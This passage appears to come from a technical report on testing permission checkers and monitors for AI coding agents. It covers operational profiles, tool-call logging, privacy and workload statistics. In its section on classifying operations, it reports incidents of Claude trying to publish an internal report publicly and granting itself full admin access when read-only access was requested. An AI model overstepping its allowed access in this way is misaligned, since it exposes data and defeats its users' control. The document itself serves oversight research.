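### How finely to divide the operations

Tool names are a convenient list of operations because every log already contains them, but they are far too coarse. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding sessions, three tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's. "Shell command" covers both listing the contents of a folder and deleting a database. A tester who sampled shell commands without dividing them further would get many folder listings and hardly any deletions, and the overall error rate would not reflect the error rate for either operation.

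A useful class of operations specifies the effect of the call, its target, whether the effect can be undone, and what the user authorised. Incidents at Anthropic show why specifying only the tool and the effect is not enough. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Both calls were uploads, but to different targets. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The user wanted a role granted, but this one gave far more access than requested.

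Whether an action is reversible may depend on facts that don't appear in the command. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to an earlier saved state, which does little harm if the developer has saved all recent work to the repository but otherwise destroys the unsaved work. Anthropic now gives the checker the repository's status before such a command. A test set that records the command without the status will contain calls that neither the checker nor a human labeller can judge properly.

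Authorisation needs the most care, because it is easy to confuse with the verdict. If one of the firm's operations were "unauthorised deletion", somebody would have to decide whether each deletion was acceptable before counting it. It is better to record whether the user's request named the action and target, implied them or didn't mention them. Anthropic followed the same principle when it graded consent and harm separately in its flagged sessions. The harm scale ranged from fully reversible local actions, such as overwriting a scratch file, to irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code.

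Tunctürk and colleagues grouped their chemicals by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is the answer the models had to find. This worked in a test, but they note that a firm could not sort a log of real requests this way and would need something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. A firm's classes of agent calls should likewise depend only on facts available before anyone labels the calls.

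Classes can also be too narrow. Six effects, five targets, two degrees of reversibility and three of authorisation would make 180 classes, many of them nearly empty, and would take about 90 staff hours at Williams's rate. A class is worth splitting only if the checker probably makes errors at different rates within it. In AmPermBench, auto mode's miss rates for job cancellations and file deletions were far apart, which is a good reason to separate them. There may be no reason to separate two ways of listing a folder.

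A shortened list for the firm could look like this. The firm and the counts are invented, and the last column shows 500 test calls divided in proportion to the counts.

| Operation | Effect | Target | Reversible | Authorisation | Calls a month | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests or a build | Runs project code | Project folder | Usually | Implied by the task | 135,000 (45%) | 225 |
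| List or search files through the shell | Reads | Developer's machine | Nothing to undo | Implied by the task | 75,000 (25%) | 125 |
| Fetch a web page or query an outside service | Sends and receives data | Outside the firm | Not once data has left | Implied or stated | 30,000 (10%) | 50 |
| Commit code | Saves a version | Local repository | Yes | Implied by the task | 24,000 (8%) | 40 |
| Install a package | Adds outside code | Developer's machine | Mostly | Implied if the project declares it | 18,000 (6%) | 30 |
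| Push code | Uploads | Shared repository | Partly | Stated | 15,000 (5%) | 25 |
| Change or delete something outside the project that the user named | Changes or deletes | Other folders, shared or production systems | Often not | Action and target stated | 2,400 (0.8%) | 4 |
| Change or delete something outside the project that the agent selected | Changes or deletes | Other folders, shared or production systems | Often not | Target not stated | 600 (0.2%) | 1 |

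The last two operations can involve exactly the same command and differ only in what the user requested. Not all of the 600 calls in the last row are dangerous. Many might remove temporary files that the agent created minutes earlier. And some of the firm's 150 dangerous calls will be pushes or web requests, so the firm still has to label calls one by one.

One test call is too few for the last operation. If the firm treats it as critical and sets an error target fifty times stricter than its overall target, Musa's formula gives 500 × 0.002 × 50 = 50 test calls. Most of these calls would still be acceptable, so they would mainly improve the estimate of false alarms for this operation.

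### Objections to operational profiles

Engineers have argued about operational profiles for decades. *Software testing with an operational profile* (Smidts et al., 2014) surveyed the profiles in use and identified many unsolved research problems in how to define and develop them. Its classification covers, among other things, where the software's boundary lies and when and how engineers develop the profile. Two competent teams could therefore follow the published methods and arrive at different profiles for the same agent.

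A new system has no history of use. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) says that the exact profile is difficult, if not impossible, to know before release, and shows that a test plan that is best for one profile can do badly under another. Its solution is to choose a plan that performs acceptably across all plausible profiles. Williams suggests starting with records from an earlier release or a similar system. If there are none, testers can give all the rare operations the same probability, or use the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately and revise them after seeing one another's. A firm that already runs agents can record their calls for a few weeks before it switches on a new checker.

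A related objection is that profiles are guesswork. The lecture slides *Software Reliability Engineering* list this as a limitation, calling profiles "often 'best guesses,'" especially for new products. Testers can at least show how uncertain the guess is by giving each operation a range of probabilities, as Tunctürk and colleagues do. If m of M recorded uses belong to an operation, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion, which the tester fixes in advance. Suppose s is 2 and the firm has never seen an agent grant somebody administrative rights. After 100 recorded calls, the range for this operation is 0 to about 2%. After 300,000 calls, the upper limit falls to about 0.0007%. That limit is too low if most of the calls came from a few long sessions, for the reasons given above.

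Some guesses matter much more than others. If outside requests turned out to be 15% of the firm's calls instead of 10%, its false-alarm rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.55%, or about 450 more false alarms a month. If the firm had swapped the shares of test runs and folder listings by mistake, the rate would stay the same, because the checker wrongly blocks 0.1% of both. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a procedure in which testers update the profile when use changes, find the parts of it that are most sensitive to change, and add tests there. In the study of hazard statements, uncertainty about the profile mattered less than the shortage of test data. Letting the share of simple chemicals vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the estimated range for the majority vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. But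 Tunctürk and colleagues chose those limits themselves, so this doesn't show that profiles matter little in general.

Testers who work without a profile still guess, because any set of tests gives some operations more weight than others. *Software Operational Profile vs. Test Profile* (Cavamura Jr et al., 2020) reports evidence that tests may not match how people use software, and that faults concentrate in the untested parts.

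The most serious objection for oversight is that frequency does not measure severity. Zhao defends the emphasis on frequency with Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. This argument is good if all failures do about the same harm, but much weaker if one of the rare ones deletes a customer database. It also depends on the population, since a failure that one firm would meet once in 5,000 years would happen about once a year among 5,000 similar firms. The maker of an agent therefore has reason to test for events that any single customer could ignore.

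Musa's answer was to set stricter targets for worse failures. The lecture slides reproduce a scale that allows one failure an hour if each costs a dollar, but only one in a billion hours if each would kill hundreds of people. According to the slides, setting separate targets for different levels of severity leads to a loss of statistical validity, presumably because each level then has few failures to count. The firm expects about 25 misses a month, and if only one or two of them affect production systems, it can't tell from a month of data whether it is meeting a stricter target for those. It should still record a severity for each operation alongside its probability, because a single average would count the loss of a production database the same as the loss of a stray test file.

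## Recording tool calls: logs, privacy and missing records

Some operations on the firm's list differ only in what the user requested, so the firm has to record users' requests along with the commands. To run a new version of the checker on last month's calls, it also needs everything the checker read at the time, plus whatever human labellers need to decide whether a call was dangerous.

### What to put in a record

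Suppose a developer at the firm asks an agent to "free up space on the shared drive". The agent lists the folders, picks one called exports-2024 and issues a command to delete it. A full record of that call would look like this.

| Field | In this example | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The request to free up space, and everything the developer wrote before it | To judge what the user authorised |
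| Earlier calls | The folder listing | To tell whether the agent created the folder or merely found it |
| Full arguments | The delete command with the complete path | To identify the action and its target |
| Tool outputs | The listing, with sizes and dates | To judge what the agent could have known |
| Permission mode and rules | Auto mode, no allow-rule for deletions | To tell whether the call reached the checker |
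| State of the target | 40 gigabytes, changed yesterday by the finance team, no backup | To judge the harm |
| Decision | Blocked, with the reason and the versions of the checker and its rules | To compare old and new verdicts |
| What followed | The agent asked the developer, who named a different folder | To find mistakes and retries |

The firm should keep tool outputs and the agent's prose, even though Claude Code's checker never receives either. Labellers need the outputs to tell whether the agent had reason to think the folder was unused, and the firm may later want to test a monitor that reads the whole session.

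The state of the target is the easiest field to lose. Messages, arguments and outputs pass through the agent as text, so ordinary logging captures them. But once a folder has been deleted, nobody can find out who was using it unless software checked beforehand. Copying every target would be expensive, so the firm could collect a few facts just before each risky call, such as the owner, the date of the last change and whether a backup exists. If the software can't find one of these facts, it should enter "unknown", because a labeller could take an empty field to mean there was no backup.

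Text logs take up little space. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) published session logs containing 28.5 million tool calls in about 63 gigabytes, or 2.2 kilobytes per call including the surrounding messages. At that rate, the firm's 300,000 calls would need less than 0.7 gigabytes a month.

### Where to record it

| Place | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's local log | Messages, calls, arguments, results and permission mode | The state of the target and later consequences |
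| Tool gateway | Calls from many users to outside tools, with arguments and results | Users' messages, calls to built-in tools, and calls blocked earlier |
| Model provider | Each request to the model, with the conversation so far | Session identifiers, and reviews that happen in the customer's systems |
| Hosting platform | Whole sessions, linked to the changes they produced | Work on developers' own machines |

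The firm's best starting point is the local log that Claude Code and Codex each save for every session by default. According to *TraceLab*, both logs include the raw text of messages, arguments and results, with a time for every event, and only the model's reasoning is encrypted. The two products use different formats, so somebody has to convert the logs to a common one. The event types they share don't include a separate one for permission decisions, so the firm should have the checker write its own log, with an identifier for each call, and join it to the local log.

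A tool gateway is a central server that relays calls to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It gives the firm one place to record calls from every department. However, it would miss most coding work, because agents run shell commands and edit files with built-in tools. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of nearly 2 million tool calls from open-source developers, only 1.4% of calls went to MCP servers that the users had installed. A gateway also doesn't receive calls that a permission checker has blocked.

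Model providers handle far more calls than any one customer, but they often can't tell which calls belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed each of 998,481 calls to the company's public interface separately, because the company had no reliable way to join requests into sessions. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interface keeps no memory between requests, the requests carry no session identifier, and proxies may hide where they came from. Wang, Lin and colleagues had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards for their study of the provider Bailian.

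A provider that can't identify sessions can usually still judge a single call in light of the messages and calls that led up to it, because an agent sends the whole conversation again with every request. The early ones can be missing in long sessions, when the agent replaces its history with a summary. This happened at least once in 9.7% of *TraceLab*'s sessions. Such a provider also can't limit how many calls it samples from each session, and Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives too much weight to deployments that make many calls in a row.

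Providers may not know whether an action was real. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. A firm that deploys an agent knows which of its own systems are test systems, so it should record with every call whether the call went to one.

A hosting platform runs the agent itself. GitHub's cloud agent platform, for example, starts each session in a fresh sandbox and links it to the pull request the agent worked on. But Richards and colleagues found that the session record often lacked the comment or instruction file that set the agent to work. Some of this text appears elsewhere in the log, but it can be hard to extract.

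### A common format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the operations `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`. The session in which an agent fixed the tests in auth.ts would produce one `invoke_agent` span, five `execute_tool` spans and one span for each request to the model.

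In OpenTelemetry, an `invoke_agent` span must include the operation name and the provider name, as well as the conversation identifier, requested model, and agent name and version when these are available. The conversation identifier lets the provider join calls into sessions, if the agent's software sets it. OpenTelemetry also defines attributes for a tool call's identifier (`gen_ai.tool.call.id`) and arguments (`gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`).

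The chat history, however, is opt-in. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required software that recorded prompts and replies to let users turn the recording off, because prompts can contain personal data and can be very large. A firm that kept the default settings could see which tools its agents ran and when, but not what anyone had asked for. It should switch on the message history, then check a few records to confirm that they include tool arguments and results.

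Even with every option switched on, the agent span has no field for the permission mode, the checker's verdict or the state of the target. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* similarly argues that the conventions identify the software that ran, which a developer needs for debugging, but not who authorised the agent and under what constraints, which an auditor would want to know. The firm would have to add its own fields for this missing information.

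Each record should also include the version of the OpenTelemetry conventions it follows. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five successive releases. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the provider, 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 covered MCP, and 1.41 required the tool's name in the name of an `execute_tool` span. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository, where they still had "Development" status and no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to change the version they use by default. Two tools in the same firm could therefore record the same event under different names, and an analyst who didn't know this might wrongly think that agents had stopped doing something.

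### The cost to privacy

The fields that a checker needs also reveal the most about users. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each and had agents carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them. Language models then guessed the attributes from the tool calls, without the conversations. They were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% without any record. Arguments and results improved accuracy the most, and accuracy rose to 32.77% when the models could link one user's tasks across all four areas.

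The models identified a specific identifier correctly in only 35 of 16,000 guesses, so the main risk in this experiment was that an observer could learn about someone's circumstances. Records of coding work probably reveal less about the developer's health, but they can contain passwords and customer data.

Baumann and colleagues removed personal details, such as names and email addresses, from prompts and replies, and used a separate program to find credentials. The firm could do the same, but replacing a password with a blank can ruin a test case, because a checker can no longer tell that an upload would have leaked the password. It would be better to insert an invented password of the same form and use it throughout the session, so that the checker can still connect the file the agent read with the upload that followed.

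*TraceLab* protects privacy more strongly. It omits the text of all messages, arguments and results, and releases only the length of that text, along with timings, token counts and pseudonyms. This is enough to study how to run models efficiently, which was its aim, but nobody can rerun a checker on it. For example, a push to a private repository and a push to a public one might both appear as a 40-character shell command. The traces that Wang and colleagues collected have the same limitation, because they contain hashes, codes that show whether two passages match but not what they contain.

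### Summaries and differential privacy

Some companies analyse the full text but let people see only summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes Clio, Anthropic's system of this kind. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size, for example 50 conversations. A second model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a third scores the summary for privacy.

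Discarding small groups is a serious problem for anyone looking for dangerous actions. If the firm's 150 dangerous calls a month were split equally among six kinds, each kind would have 25, and a minimum of 50 would remove them all. Lowering the minimum might not help, because the system groups conversations by topic. A deletion that went too far would probably be grouped with hundreds of harmless clean-ups, and the summary would describe those. Anthropic's study of tool calls, which also excluded small groups, found some high-risk ones, but the company suspects that many were tests. Deliberate tests can produce enough similar calls to pass the minimum, while real accidents may each be different.

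The protection is also incomplete, since Annamalai and colleagues showed that private details could still leak into the summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that an independent audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker and that only formal guarantees are enough.

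The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy. It applies to a procedure M that includes some randomness, and to any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record. For every set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the analyst chooses. If ε is 0.1, adding one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, plus δ. An outsider who reads the result therefore learns very little about whether a particular record was in the data. This also means the procedure can't reliably publish a command that occurs in only one record. The guarantee requires this loss of rare details, so better engineering won't remove it.

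*Urania* (2025) introduced the first method for summarising conversations under this guarantee, and its output contains only keywords that several conversations share. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system, Calliope, that also starts from keywords. A model extracts a few from each conversation, and the system counts them, adds random noise to the counts and keeps only keywords above a threshold. A model then turns these into a tree of topics, which the system publishes with approximate sizes. When Cohen and colleagues tightened the privacy setting, Urania's groups deteriorated quickly, while Calliope's topics are designed to become more general. If no keyword passes the threshold, the model invents plausible topics from its general knowledge. A firm that used such a tree as its list of operations could end up describing what agents in general are likely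 to do.

Organisations can also share artificial requests in place of real ones. In *SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026), several organisations jointly train a model to write requests. They also publish a noisy count of how often people used each tool. The counts determine how many requests the model writes for each tool, and tools below a threshold get none. In a simulation with five organisations, the artificial requests raised how often an agent's top five choices included a correct tool from 32.3% to 57.2% of test requests, when the tool had a record of past use. For tools without one, the result was about two points worse. The requests in this simulation came from language models, so it's unclear how well the method would reproduce what real users write.

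This approach roughly preserves the popularity of common tools and the style of requests, but it doesn't produce the arguments, outputs or verdicts that a checker test needs. The firm could use artificial requests to start new sessions in a test environment, but the calls in those sessions would depend on the agent and the environment.

Differential privacy can still preserve the base rate if the firm labels its calls before it publishes anything. Suppose it releases only the number of dangerous calls, 150, and protects individual calls with ε = 1. The standard method adds noise with an average size of one call, which barely changes the count. But to protect whole sessions, each of which might contain up to 50 dangerous calls, the firm would have to add noise averaging about 50, so the published figure could easily be 100 or 200. The firm needs the complete records for its own tests, so it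 has to protect them by limiting who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Public datasets

| Dataset | How its creators collected it | Size | Text of the calls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | From public GitHub pages, without asking developers to opt in | 635,886 sessions, 28.5 million calls | Kept | Local work and private repositories; 98.8% of runs used one agent |
| SWE-chat | From developers who installed a logging tool and published their logs | Almost 18,000 sessions, 2 million calls | Kept | Private company code and abandoned work |
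| *TraceLab* | From the local logs of 43 developers | 4,265 sessions, 432,510 calls | Removed | Anything outside the daily work of a small group, mostly research |

According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with GitHub Copilot in a fourth, much larger study. They published only aggregate results, so there is no data to test on.

The session counts in the table aren't comparable. In AgentLogs, a session is one run of the agent, so a developer who asks for a correction starts a new session. The other two datasets count the whole conversation as one session. SWE-chat's 18,000 sessions are therefore best compared with AgentLogs' 363,624 tasks, which makes AgentLogs about 20 times larger, rather than the 35 times found by comparing session counts.

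AgentLogs covers 40,565 public repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and includes sessions that failed. Because the platform displays these logs publicly, Richards and colleagues didn't have to rely on volunteers. That removes one source of bias, but it also means the dataset uses the work of people who never agreed to take part. The researchers kept account names but not profile details such as email addresses. The collection is far from representative of all coding agents. Only 2.2% of the repositories they examined had used the platform, and almost every run used GitHub's own Copilot agent in a temporary sandbox, where it probably has few chances to damage a company's production database.

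Changes in logging can also look like changes in behaviour. Between 24 November and 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in AgentLogs were requests to review code, which are rare at all other times. Richards and colleagues think the increase appeared because GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions. A tester who sampled calls from those weeks would get a badly distorted profile.

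SWE-chat is closer to everyday work on a developer's own machine and covers eight widely used agents. But it misses sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, because the logging tool, Entire, publishes a session's log only when the developer saves the resulting code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, whose developers presumably know more about coding agents than most.

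Baumann and colleagues estimated how much the missing sessions could lower the average success score, which was 73.2 out of 100 for recorded sessions. If 10% of all sessions had ended in complete failure and left no record, the true average would be 0.9 × 73.2 = 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2. The same method works for the base rate of dangerous actions. Suppose the firm observes a rate of 0.05%, but 10% of its calls are missing and dangerous actions are five times as common among them as among the recorded ones. The true base rate would be 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.25% = 0.07%. The factor of five is a guess, but developers may well abandon a session because the agent did something alarming.

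AgentLogs and SWE-chat keep both the arguments and the prompts, so testers could run a checker on many of their calls, though often without the state of the target. Some of the missing settings may be in the agents' configuration files, which developers often store with their code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, point out that some agents' files list which actions need approval. They also warn that such traces are incomplete, differ between agents and change quickly. The firm can try out its methods on the public datasets before its own records are ready, but it can't take its frequencies from those datasets.

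### Calls that never enter the log

Even the most careful log lacks some information, because the oversight system affects what happens. Statisticians call a record censored when observation stops before the outcome is known. If the checker blocks the deletion of exports-2024, the firm never finds out whether anyone would have missed the folder.

Refusals also add retries to the log. At the firm, the checker blocks about 1,324 calls a month, counting true and false alarms. If each refusal led to one retry, retries would make up only 0.4% of all calls, but they could be concentrated in a few operations. Suppose 100 of the refused calls were attempts to change or delete agent-selected targets outside the project, and each led to another attempt of the same kind. Then 100 of the 600 such calls in the log would be there only because of the checker. The firm should therefore link each retry to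 the refused call so that it can count first attempts separately.

Users also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Interruptions often come just before the agent would start carrying out a plan. The call an agent uses to ask to leave planning mode made up 0.1% of all calls in SWE-chat, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. When a user rejects a plan at that point, the log contains none of the planned actions.

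Dividing the number of dangerous calls by the number of recorded calls corrects for sessions that users cut short, but only if users interrupt dangerous and harmless work equally often. Some interruptions are unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. In another 32%, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, and some of them may have stopped the agent just before it did damage.

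Other actions are never attempted. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. An agent that already had the credentials might have gone ahead. If the firm's log contains no deletions from the production database, its agents may be careful, or they may just not have the password. It's also hard to correct for this using figures from other studies, because those figures differ. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported, and they don't explain the difference.

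The firm can avoid some of these gaps by running a new checker alongside its existing controls for a few weeks and recording its verdicts without enforcing them. The log then shows what agents do when this checker doesn't block their calls. If developers are still approving calls by hand, their refusals will still affect what the log records. Switching off every control would remove that effect, but it would also let dangerous calls run, so the firm could do it only on disposable copies of its systems, where deleting a folder does no real damage.

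## Describing the workload: frequencies, long tails and sequences

The invented firm's log grows by 300,000 checked calls a month, which is too many to read. Before sampling them, the firm needs to summarize how often each operation occurs, how long sessions run, and which calls tend to follow which. Workload characterization has provided such summaries for decades. In *Workload Characterization*, Calzarossa, Massari and Tessera (2016) survey its use for websites, social networks, video services, mobile apps and cloud computing.

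### From a log to a model

*Mining the Workload of Real Grid Computing Systems* (Guazzone, 2014) divides the work into analysis and modelling. In practice, analysts usually take five steps.

The firm begins by choosing features. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent workload by four factors: the requests, the tools and environments, the models, and the structure that coordinates them. All four belong in the firm's description, because a new model or a new way of dividing up the work can produce different calls from the same request. For each call, the firm would add the operation, the target, what the user authorised, how many calls ago the user last wrote, and whether the previous call failed.

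The next step is to look at the distribution of each feature separately, using percentiles as well as the mean, because a few very long sessions can raise the mean far above the typical session length.

Analysts then group similar sessions or calls. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each session to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sessions, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The result depends heavily on the scale of each feature. If the firm describes a session by its number of calls and by the share of them that delete something, from 0 to 1, a difference of 20 calls counts twenty times as much as the difference between a session with no deletions and one with only deletions. Unless the firm rescales the features, it will get groups of short, medium and long sessions and learn nothing about deletions.

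*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) clustered the turns in a week of GitHub Copilot use into six types. The most common (30.5% of turns) consisted mainly of reading code, and another 20.2% used no tools. Turns with repeated failures made up only 9.1%, but a typical one contained 34 batches of tool calls, nearly all with a single call. If these turns also averaged about 34 calls, they produced roughly 40% of all tool calls. Clusters summarise common behaviour well but, like Clio's summaries, they can hide a dangerous call among similar harmless ones.

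The fourth step is to model order and timing by counting how often one kind of call follows another and measuring the time between calls. Finally, analysts check the model against data they didn't use to build it. The firm could build its model from the first three weeks of a month and compare it with the fourth week.

Checking each feature of artificial data separately isn't enough. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, couldn't release their records of Microsoft 365 agents, so they wrote a program that generates artificial ones. For session length, idle gaps and the reuse of stored results, the cumulative curves of the real and artificial data were never more than 10 percentage points apart. They then tested several memory-management policies on both. Switching from the simplest policy to the best one reduced recomputation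 of earlier work by a factor of 2.45 on the real data and 2.50 on the artificial data. A version of the generator that matched each feature's distribution but ignored the connections between features did not reproduce this improvement.

The comparison apparently used the same trace that supplied the generator's settings, which is an easier test than using held-out data. The second half of the check is still worth copying. If the firm ever generates artificial sessions, it should run its checker on both artificial and real sessions and see whether the false-alarm rates agree.

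### A few long sessions make most of the calls

The firm's overnight migration, which accounted for half of all calls in a set of 100 sessions, is an invented example, but real traces are nearly as lopsided. In *TraceLab*, the median session has 25 tool calls, the mean is 101, and the 99th percentile is 1,438. The longest 1% of sessions, about 43 of them, therefore made at least 14% of all calls, while the shorter half made at most 12%.

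*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger concentration on a general-purpose agent platform, where users do office work and data analysis as well as coding. In a sample of 11.7 million requests to the model, the top 5% of sessions accounted for 56.1% of requests and the top 10% for 67.9%.

| Trace | What it counts | Median per session | Mean | Upper tail |
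|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceLab* | Tool calls | 25 | 101 | 176 at the 90th percentile, 1,438 at the 99th |
| GitHub Copilot (Liu and colleagues) | Tool calls | 13 | 43.6 | 111 at the 90th |
| AgentLogs (Richards and colleagues) | Tool calls | Not stated | 45.6 | Not stated |
| General-purpose platform (Zheng and colleagues) | Requests to the model | 2 | about 12 | 76 at the 95th, 250 at the 99th |
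| Microsoft 365 research agent (Arya and colleagues) | Requests to the model | 13 | about 25 | 160 at the 99th |
| Microsoft 365 coding agent (Arya and colleagues) | Logged events, mostly tool calls | 14 | about 137 | 963 at the 99th |

The rows count different things, so the firm should be cautious about comparing them. For coding agents, counting model requests gives nearly the same total as counting tool calls (Copilot averages 40.6 and 43.6 per session). The definition of a session matters more. In Richards and colleagues' dataset, a whole task, which may include several sessions, averages about 78 calls, closer to *TraceLab*'s mean.

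In every row that has both figures, the mean is well above the median, which limits what a tester can learn from a small number of sessions. A random sample of 100 sessions from the general-purpose platform would include about five from the top 5%, and those five would contain more than half of the sample's requests. The test result would then depend largely on which five were drawn.

The distribution of individual commands also has a long tail. In a production search agent that made 373,678 searches, Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries occurred more than once, and these made up 67.3% of all searches. The remaining third or so were queries that appeared only once. If a firm's shell commands follow a similar pattern, a checker's average error rate will mostly reflect how it handles a limited number of repeated commands, though its mistakes may be concentrated among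 commands that appear only once. The firm should report both the total number of commands in its test set and the number of distinct ones.

### What the tools are

The top three tools in the Copilot trace were reading a file (35.0% of calls), running a terminal command (17.0%) and replacing text in a file (9.8%). Together they accounted for 62% of calls, well below the top-three shares in *TraceLab*. Copilot has separate tools for builds and code searches, which other agents often run through the shell, so the lower share doesn't mean that its work is more varied.

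The share of shell calls varies for the same reason. It was 52.2% on the general-purpose platform and 37.4% in AgentLogs, where file operations made up another 39.9%. A checker that exempts file reads and project edits, as Claude Code's does, would receive roughly a quarter of all calls with Copilot's mix of tools, but nearly 60% with the platform's. The firm can't copy either mix, and its own figures will change if it switches to a product that divides work among tools differently.

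Some tool calls only wait for an earlier command to finish. Agents often use write_stdin this way, and it accounted for about a quarter of the Codex calls that *TraceLab* could time. If the firm counted every wait as an acceptable action, its false-alarm rate would fall without any improvement in the checker. It would do better to count write_stdin calls separately, or to leave out those that send nothing to the running command. A call that answers a prompt such as "Delete all files?" is a real action and has to stay.

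### How risky the calls are

None of these traces measures danger. The largest attempt to measure it is Anthropic's February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls to its public interface. Claude read each call in context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 on risk and on how independently the agent was acting. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

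Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most groups had low risk scores. The highest average listed was 6.0, for calls that hid a way to steal access keys inside ordinary-looking features, though many of these may have been tests. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval.

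The 0.8% is the share of actions that are irreversible, not the base rate of dangerous actions. Most emails to customers are irreversible but acceptable, and a reversible action can be dangerous if it exposes data for an hour. The firm's invented base rate of 0.05% is sixteen times lower, which is not a contradiction because the two figures measure different things.

The 0.8% is also sensitive to small labelling errors. If Claude wrongly judged 0.5% of the reversible calls to be irreversible, and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true share would be about 0.3%. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the calls. They found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the 80% as an upper limit.

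Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level of the risk score, and says that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single one. A score of 4 therefore has no agreed meaning that the firm could turn into a rule for blocking calls. Averages also hide exceptions. A group with 99 calls scored 1 and one call scored 10 has an average of 1.09, but that one call might be the only one that a checker ought to stop.

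The study is most useful to the firm as a design to copy. The firm could have a model score the firm's calls for risk and reversibility, then use the scores to decide which calls people should look at first. The firm has an advantage over Anthropic here because its staff are allowed to read the calls and correct the model. It should keep the individual scores as well as the group averages.

### Sequences as Markov chains

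A list of frequencies leaves out the order of calls. A Markov usage model includes it by giving the probability of each possible next call, assuming that this depends only on the current call. James Whittaker and Michael Thomason introduced such models to software testing in the 1990s. Testers estimate the probabilities by counting. If 3,000 of 10,000 recorded reads were immediately followed by an edit, the probability of going from a read to an edit is 0.3. Testers can then generate any number of artificial sessions by starting at the first state and choosing each next call at random with these probabilities.

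Here is a small invented model of a coding session that always starts with a read.

| Current call | Next: Read | Next: Edit | Next: Shell | Next: End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Edit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shell | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

The probability of a particular session is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, after its opening test run, the agent fixed auth.ts with two reads, an edit and a shell command, then ended the session. That sequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.3 = 4.5%.

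The model also gives the expected number of calls of each kind. Let r, e and s be the expected numbers of reads, edits and shell calls in a session. There is one read at the start, and every other call follows from an earlier one, so

r = 1 + 0.5r + 0.5s

e = 0.3r + 0.2s

s = 0.2r + e

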